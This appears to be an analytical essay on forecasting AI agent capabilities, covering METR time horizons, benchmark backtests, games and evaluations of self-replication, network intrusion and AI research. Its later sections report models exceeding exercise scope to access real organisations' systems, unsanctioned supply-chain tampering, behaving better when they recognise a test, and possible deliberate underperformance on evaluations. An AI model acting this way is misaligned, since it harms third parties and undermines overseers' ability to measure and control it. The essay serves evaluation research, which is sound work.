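Ord's half-life model assumes a constant risk of failure per minute, so it predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. In METR's formula, that corresponds to a slope b of about 1.22. The measured curves are shallower. According to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, whereas the half-life model would predict 44 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, whereas the model would predict nearly four.

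Part of this difference comes from the shape of METR's curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only seconds or minutes. A logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures unless it is shallow, so they flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the change only improved its results.

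The choice of curve makes an even larger difference for tasks much longer than the horizon. For a task that takes a person 25 hours, METR's curve gives GPT-5 about a one in eight chance of success, while the half-life model gives it about one in 2,000. Both models fit the shorter tasks reasonably well, so a forecaster can't use those tasks to decide which model to trust for a project that takes days.

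### The estimates and their errors

The table gives METR's estimates from an expanded suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The figures for Opus 4.6 are later estimates quoted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
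| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon is 3.6 hours here instead of 2 hours 17 minutes mainly because METR changed the tasks. The same change cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In March 2026, METR also removed a mistaken penalty that had made every curve too shallow, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Every row except the last predates that correction.

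The intervals widen as models approach the limit of the suite's longest tasks. The suite contained no task longer than 30 hours and only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest. Its review found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest are also likely to have overestimated lengths, which would inflate the horizons of the best models, perhaps by a large amount. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

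A few tasks can have a large effect on a horizon estimate. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, five public AI research tasks on which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks.

METR estimates that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human times to the analysis and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, however, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were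 twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too, but the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would change if the error in the human times depended on the length of the task, for example because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The same proportional growth in time horizon may also require different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard the tasks are for AI instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude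 3.7 Sonnet was in this easier range, so extrapolating from it meant relying on a period when progress looked faster than it was. The horizon has nevertheless grown even faster since.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The new suite includes much longer tasks than the old one. The models still did worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgment.

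### Forecasts of the horizon itself

Forecasts of the time horizon have been both too high and too low. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then. METR had just measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and the first model in the table above with a horizon of more than 8 hours came out six months later. Greenblatt had treated the faster scenario as a serious possibility but not as a central forecast, so the miss was mild.

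Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made the opposite error. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. The next month, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In a March 5 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

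If a work week means 40 hours, the figure reported in November is 1.7 times Cotra's January median and less than half of the revised March forecast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the January forecast was too low by less than three months of progress, and the March forecast was too high by almost five. Cotra was right to raise the forecast but apparently raised it too far. Neither error is certain, because the November figure is approximate and METR's measurements at this length are very imprecise. The interval for Opus 4.6 alone included both 24 and 40 hours. Cotra also said that METR might be unable to measure horizons this long by the end of the year.

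Extrapolating one year from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours gives about 19 hours using the doubling time since 2019, 37 hours using the one since 2023 and 92 hours using the one since 2024, a nearly fivefold range. The 2023 starting date would have given a good forecast, the closest of the three to the outcome, but nobody had a strong reason to prefer it in advance.

Forecasters underestimated a related measure, the time horizon of models that answer without first writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that its team had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The team now estimates that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a low-end estimate of 8 minutes. Astra therefore passed the 2028 figure more than a year early and may already have reached the end-of-decade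 figure.

### Backtests of six methods

A backtest applies a forecasting method to old data and compares its predictions with what happened next. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated.

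Two methods predicted a benchmark score directly, one from the computing used in training and the other from the release date. The other four used training computing or release date to predict a general measure of ability, then predicted the score from that measure. The measure was either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results on other benchmarks. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

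| Intermediate measure | Starting from computing | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-step comparisons, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. But there are few leading models in any period, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead. The six benchmarks also consisted mostly of questions and short exercises rather than long tasks.

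Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo, the easiest data to get, to predict how agents would do at three kinds of longer work. They predicted that agents with the best available harness would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in January 2026. The best score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was about six points too high. The scenario *AI 2027* was further off. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that it required 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

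For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the human experts' baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That date was probably too late. By March 2026, METR had recorded pass rates of 86% to 100% for Opus 4.6 on the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 had not already mastered. A pass in METR's scoring is not exactly the same as matching the experts' baseline, so we can't calculate the error precisely. The interval also spanned nearly eight years, so almost any outcome would have fallen inside it.

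The harness mattered more than the forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the team's simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. The difference moved the forecast for a 90% score from January 2028 to March 2026, even though the models were expected to improve at the same rate. Scores in the MineRL contests depended just as heavily on the help the rules allowed.

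### Games on the scale of human time

General-purpose models have not consistently finished games at about the time their software horizon reached the game's length, as they would have if human time measured difficulty in the same way everywhere.

| Game | Time a person needs | Result with a general model | Software horizon at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in Minecraft | about 15 minutes | found in 67.5% of attempts, May 2023 | under 4 minutes |
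| Pokémon Red | tens of hours | finished by o3 and GPT-5, by August 2025 | 2 to 3.6 hours |
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games | about 8 minutes | Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, March 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Minecraft, up to the Ender Dragon | median of 45 hours | finished, September and October 2026 | about a work week |

In the first two rows, models could complete longer tasks in games than in software. GPT-5 finished a game that takes a person roughly ten times as long as the software tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate. The third row shows a large gap in the other direction. Opus 4.6 could do about half of software tasks that take a person a working day, but it made almost no progress in puzzles that take a person eight minutes, about one-ninetieth as long. For the Ender Dragon, the game and software task lengths were about equal.

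Some of the early successes reflect how people score games. Finishing a game once counts as a success, often with no time limit, whereas METR's horizon requires success in half of the attempts within a limit. Interfaces also helped, since hand-written scripts moved the player in *Ghost in the Minecraft*. The ARC-AGI-3 score instead made the model look less capable, because its formula penalises wasted actions heavily and the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning.

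The tasks also differ in what makes them long. METR wants tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. It does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because different people could solve them independently. Pokémon is somewhere in between, because the player's team and position carry over from one town to the next, but beating the fourth champion rarely depends on exactly how the player beat the third.

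Cotra argues that most very long projects can be split up. An hour spent debugging one failing test is hard to share among several people, but teams routinely divide a month's work. Cotra compares such projects to a school exam with a hundred questions, which amounts to a hundred 30-second tasks. If that is right, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and its time horizon, measured in hours of solo work, would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

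A colleague of Cotra's at METR therefore suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large human team would need. The Minecraft run gives an idea of how much this could matter, because its four agents took 27 hours of elapsed time but played for about 109 hours in total. Nobody has timed a team of four people on the same goal, so the run can only be placed on the scale based on solo human time.

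The time a task takes humans is a poor basis for converting a game result into a software time horizon, or the reverse. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Growth rates may be more comparable, since METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but a forecaster still needs at least one measured success rate in the new field to set the trend's starting point.

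### Specially trained agents lost their lead

Until 2025, an agent trained for a particular game usually finished it before a general model did. In Minecraft, specially trained agents found diamonds in 2020, about three years before the first language-model agents did. The lead was much shorter in Pokémon. A team including David Rubinstein reported in February 2025 that a small network trained with reinforcement learning had finished Pokémon Red, about three months before Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue.

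In 2026, general models beat the hardest games before specialised systems did. A general model won NetHack, where years of specialised training had produced nothing close to a win, and general models killed the Ender Dragon in Minecraft. Lumine 2 shows that specialised training still helps when an agent has to play from the screen without pausing the game. Four games are a small sample, and the selection is biased towards games that became famous challenges.

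Before 2025, a forecaster could treat a specialised agent's success at a task as an early warning that general models might follow. The lead time had already shrunk to a few months for Pokémon, and there was no warning at all for NetHack. If no specialised system could do a dangerous task, that would now be weak evidence that general models can't.

### From test tasks to real work

Horizons measured on clean test tasks may overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used a general index of AI ability to estimate that the best model on September 1 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This was 133 times the figure Naam derived for real research tasks at OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI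 and 9 minutes at Google.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and some tasks that employees give agents may be impossible. The gap also looks smaller at 50% success. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, about a thirteenth of a work week.

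Even a thirteenfold gap would matter to a forecaster, and METR's own findings also suggest a gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Games resemble METR's tasks in that the rules are fixed and the game itself shows whether the player has won.

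The gap could also be smaller for some dangerous tasks than for research. An intruder knows whether a stolen password works, and a program that copies itself can check that the copy is running. But defenders of a real network don't publish its rules and may change them during the attack.

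## Tests and incidents of dangerous autonomy, and what games add to them

Evaluators can measure some dangerous capabilities almost directly. They have tested self-replication one part at a time, run whole attacks on simulated networks, and counted the research tasks that agents finish inside AI companies. Games are most useful to forecasters where these tests leave gaps.

### Self-replication, tested in pieces

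METR began its tests in 2023 with *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which gave four simple agents 12 tasks that involved acquiring resources, copying themselves or adapting to new problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. METR warned that these results gave little assurance about the next generation of models, and that further training could make even the existing ones much more capable.

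In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to estimate success rates too low to observe. They split tasks into milestones and measured success at each, and had an expert choose the best of several actions the agent proposed. Choosing one of eight actions supplies at most three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. An agent that needed ten such choices received up to 30 bits of help, so its chance of making them all unaided would be about 1 in 2³⁰, or one in a billion.

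Both methods tend to give estimates that are too low, as Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). An agent may finish a task without reaching every milestone, much as a Minecraft player can find an iron pickaxe in a village chest instead of crafting one. Some of the actions the expert rejected might also have worked.

Google DeepMind also commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would score highly on its tests. Their median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability. For cyber capability, the 2026 results described below fit the early part of that range better.

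The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a larger set of self-replication tests, RepliBench, in April 2025. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights, running the copy on other computers and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine groups when given the hardest versions. If tries are independent, an even chance over ten tries means only about a 7% chance per try. The models had the most trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that none of them was a credible threat, but that the ability to self-replicate could emerge soon.

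By December 2025, two of the best models succeeded in more than 60% of AISI's self-replication tests, though AISI still thought a real attempt would probably fail. Such a score is hard to convert into a chance of completing the whole task. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four 13% of the time. But the stages are unlikely to be equally hard, and each test gives the model a fresh start.

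### Intrusion, tested from start to finish

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With a budget of ten million tokens, the average number of steps completed in the corporate attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run reached 22 steps. Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

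In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack, as reported in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's simulations. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed both, including the industrial one.

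The product rule helps explain how completions could appear so quickly. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first step the model fails. An average of 9.8 steps then corresponds to a 91% success rate per step and a 5% chance of finishing. To finish 30% of attempts, a model needs a 96% success rate per step. The real steps differed in difficulty and the token budgets may have differed too, so this is only a rough calculation. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would have seen no progress until April, even though the number of steps completed rose steadily over 18 months of model releases.

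Designers usually build a way into a cyber range, which could make it easier to break into than a real network. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, and its design went through a security review. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

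Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence, on that network under those conditions. The conditions were favourable because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can find its own way through an unfamiliar network, but no evidence about whether it can avoid being caught.

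Outside the simulations, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a real computing system. One found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. This cost under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

These capabilities have grown faster than AISI expected. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The next models exceeded that trend. The tests limited how many tokens a model could use, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without this limit, success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate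 a reliable time horizon.

### AI research, measured inside the companies

AI companies can measure automated research on real work, because agents are already doing some of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished tasks that researchers delegated to them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

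If agents had a constant chance of failing per hour of human work, doubling the length of a task would have cut October's 46% to 21%. The actual figure was 35%, but this may be because researchers delegate only the long tasks they expect an agent to manage. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the improvement.

Success depended heavily on the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An average over all research tasks is therefore a poor guide to any particular one. Many of the longer successes also involved human help. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, an earlier OpenAI report covering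 six months found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

Task success doesn't show how much faster research is going overall. METR investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

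Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The speed-up still surprised at least one well-informed forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

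Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more computing. If computing grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, the productivity of labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up, a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find.

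That figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. If labour accounted for 70% of the effect instead of half, it would need to be only about three to five times as productive to produce the same speed-up in algorithms. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate, but people can misjudge their own productivity.

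Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, defined roughly as twice the fastest rate before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two organisations could disagree about whether AI had reached a capability even with inside access.

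### When a test reaches real systems

Evaluators test on copies of real systems to avoid harming anyone, but several tests in 2026 reached the real systems. In one exercise, AISI compared two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models that had internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

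Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four further cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. According to Anthropic, the models kept to their assigned exercise and never hid what they did. But Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic's researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real.

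Unintended actions also occurred outside cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data, in some cases on US government sites. The known impact was minimal.

Incidents can show what a model does to systems whose owners never prepared for a test. They also show how a model behaves when it has no reason to think anyone is evaluating it, which tests often can't show. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that models typically know when they are being tested and behave better as a result. The four Anthropic cases are weaker evidence on this point because the models had been told they were in an exercise.

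The number of known incidents depends on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cases. It later extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Failed attempts that leave little trace may never be counted, so a count of incidents can't replace a success rate.

Tests of how models behave can also contradict each other. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test with a difficult or impossible task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. In simulations by AISI, Astra was worse than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) covers cases in which Astra was told only to complete a cyber exercise but tampered with software that other people rely on. This happened in 29.2%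 of the simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). Because the two tests ranked the models in opposite orders, neither can support a general claim about which is safer.

### The inference from games

Games are evidence about what an agent can do over a long task, not about what it will choose to do. Using them to forecast dangerous capabilities requires two assumptions. The first is that dangerous tasks are long chains of steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones, as in the diamond task. The second is that the ingredients that let agents complete such chains in games are also available for dangerous tasks. If both are true, an agent that can already do much of a dangerous task may soon be able to do all of it.

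The first premise fits intrusion well. AISI's corporate attack has 32 steps, and an agent that gets stuck halfway doesn't reach the target. Self-replication also has a natural order, since a copy needs a computer before it can run. The premise fits AI research much less well, because people and agents can work on many projects in parallel, and each can be useful even if the others fail. The danger there comes from the overall speed of progress, which can rise gradually without a milestone like the first diamond.

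The second premise has to be checked ingredient by ingredient.

| | Minecraft | Self-replication | Cyber-intrusion | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples | vast amounts of video | many for ordinary server work, few for the whole task | many exercises and written reports | papers, code and company records |
| Cheap practice | yes | for the parts, in sealed copies | yes, on simulated networks | for small experiments, not large training runs |
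| Checkable reward | yes | yes, though lasting survival takes time to check | yes | for test scores, less so for the value of an idea |
| Prior knowledge | a great deal | a great deal for ordinary server work | a great deal | a great deal, but companies keep recent methods secret |
| Repairable errors | nearly all | many, until somebody shuts the system down | many, until an alarm goes off | most, at a cost in time and computing |
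| Active opponents | monsters that do not learn | service providers and investigators | security teams | none |

Intrusion has nearly all the features that helped in games. It lacks a video archive like the one VPT learned from, but Zero Energy shows that a general-purpose model can now do without one. Astra's skill also doesn't seem to come only from remembering known weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on software vulnerabilities from the previous three months, which should have been new to them, and Astra succeeded on 39%, compared with 5.5% for Sol. Astra had scored 100% on an older set. Familiarity may well have helped there, though the newer problems may also have been harder.

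Self-replication lacks some of these features. Evaluators can reproduce each part in a sealed environment, but it is harder to simulate the people who would notice an unexplained bill or a suspicious account. The first success is especially important to forecast because errors might become easier to repair afterward. If one copy of the agent shut down, another could try again.

AI research includes many tasks that are quick to try and can be checked, which is probably why agents now do so much of the implementation. Choosing a promising direction is harder to practise because the result may not be clear for months. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' judgment, although they credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping to find key ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

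### How long partial progress lasts

The conclusion of the argument is about timing, and the record on timing is mixed.

| Task | Partial progress by a general-purpose model | Full success by a general-purpose model | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step corporate attack | 22 steps in the best run, February 2026 | April 2026 | about two months |
| Pokémon Red or Blue | three of eight badges, February 2025 | May 2025 | about three months |
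| ARC-AGI-3 private games | score of 7.8%, July 2026 | over 97%, by mid-November 2026 | at most about four months |
| Minecraft, up to the Ender Dragon | diamonds in 67.5% of attempts, May 2023 | September 2026 | about three years and four months |

The intervals range from two months to more than three years. They depend on which milestone counts as partial progress, and hindsight makes it easy to pick one that suits the argument. The harness also changed in most of the rows, and the Pokémon models came from different companies.

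Still, the long interval in Minecraft is a counterexample. Getting a diamond takes a small part of the time needed to finish the game, and the later stages require skills that mining doesn't, such as fighting a dragon that keeps healing. The agents in the other three rows had already faced much of what made their tasks hard. Partial progress is therefore a better warning that success is near when the remaining steps resemble the completed ones.

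There is also no reliable way to convert a score into a distance from success. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, so a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. An agent that completes 22 of 32 steps has not necessarily come 69% of the way, so a forecaster can safely use only the order of the scores.

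### Objections to learning from games

Minecraft has fixed rules and lets players return after they die, whereas a real attack or a real copy may get only one chance. A win after 605 deaths is therefore weak evidence of an agent's chances in a task where one mistake ends the attempt. These differences limit the use of games as evidence less than they seem to, because NetHack gives the player one life and a general model won it in September 2026. Attackers can also often try again with another target.

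The lack of intelligent opponents is harder to answer. A Minecraft monster doesn't study a player's habits and block the route they used yesterday. AlphaStar outranked nearly all StarCraft II players, so learning systems can beat people who adapt to them, but it needed enormous practice in a game with fixed rules. Direct tests don't provide the missing evidence either, since Zero Energy had no defenders. Better evidence would have to come from cyber ranges where a security team responds to the attack. Games of either kind would play a minor role.

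Solved games are also a selected sample. Researchers write about the games that agents beat, and famous challenges attract more effort than most tasks. An estimate of how often agents overcome hard tasks would therefore be too high if it used only these successes. The 2016 expert survey, whose errors roughly cancelled out, avoids this problem because Grace and colleagues fixed their list of tasks in advance. Selection matters less for the weaker claim that a long task can go from partial to full success within months, since a few examples are enough to show this.

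A game such as Minecraft also gives a model less reason to hold back than a direct test of a dangerous capability, which the model may recognise and then refuse or deliberately do badly on. METR has begun to study how well models could tamper with evaluations in this way. If a model can manage a day-long game but fails early in a much shorter dangerous task, evaluators should check whether it tried. The mismatch alone does not show that the model held back, because it may lack the specific skills for the task, as models that did well at software lacked the skills for ARC-AGI-3.

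### Rules for evaluators and forecasters

Evaluators should record how far each attempt gets and how often agents pass each step they reach. They should also note when an agent skips a step, because a shortcut can make the milestones misleading. How often they test also matters, because a company that tested only twice a year could have missed the entire two months between a run of 22 steps and the first complete attack.

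A failed test is informative only if the harness was good. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Andrzejewski describes a Minecraft agent whose task was to fill a marked area with diamond blocks using the game's building commands. After about 14 actions it started placing other blocks, and it later began building a castle of gold and glass. It failed in all five attempts. When a second model periodically checked the actions and restated the goal, the agent succeeded in all five. Because the agent didn't have to play the game in the ordinary way, the experiment isn't evidence about mining diamonds, but it does show that a simple addition can turn complete failure into consistent success. Evaluators of dangerous tasks should try such additions before an attacker does, and should raise the token limit until further increases stop improving results.

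Both results and forecasts should state the conditions. For example, a forecast might give a 40% chance that, by the end of 2027, a model without human help will take over a simulated corporate network with an active security team in at least 10 of 20 attempts. Each attempt would be limited to 48 hours and $1,000. This forecast can be scored, while "AI will be able to hack a company" is too vague. Test reports need the same details, along with whether the safeguards were on and whether anything gave the model a head start.

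Evaluators should treat one success as proof that a task is possible, and repeat the test before calling an agent reliable. The number of attempts matters just as much when all of them fail, because ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and even 100 with a rate of almost 3%.

For a dangerous task, a 3% success rate may be far too high. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have more than a three-in-four chance of succeeding at least once. At $50 each, the price of the fastest Zero Energy run, those attempts would cost $2,500. To rule out such an attack, evaluators would need thousands of failed runs or evidence that defenders would stop the attacker after the first few attempts.
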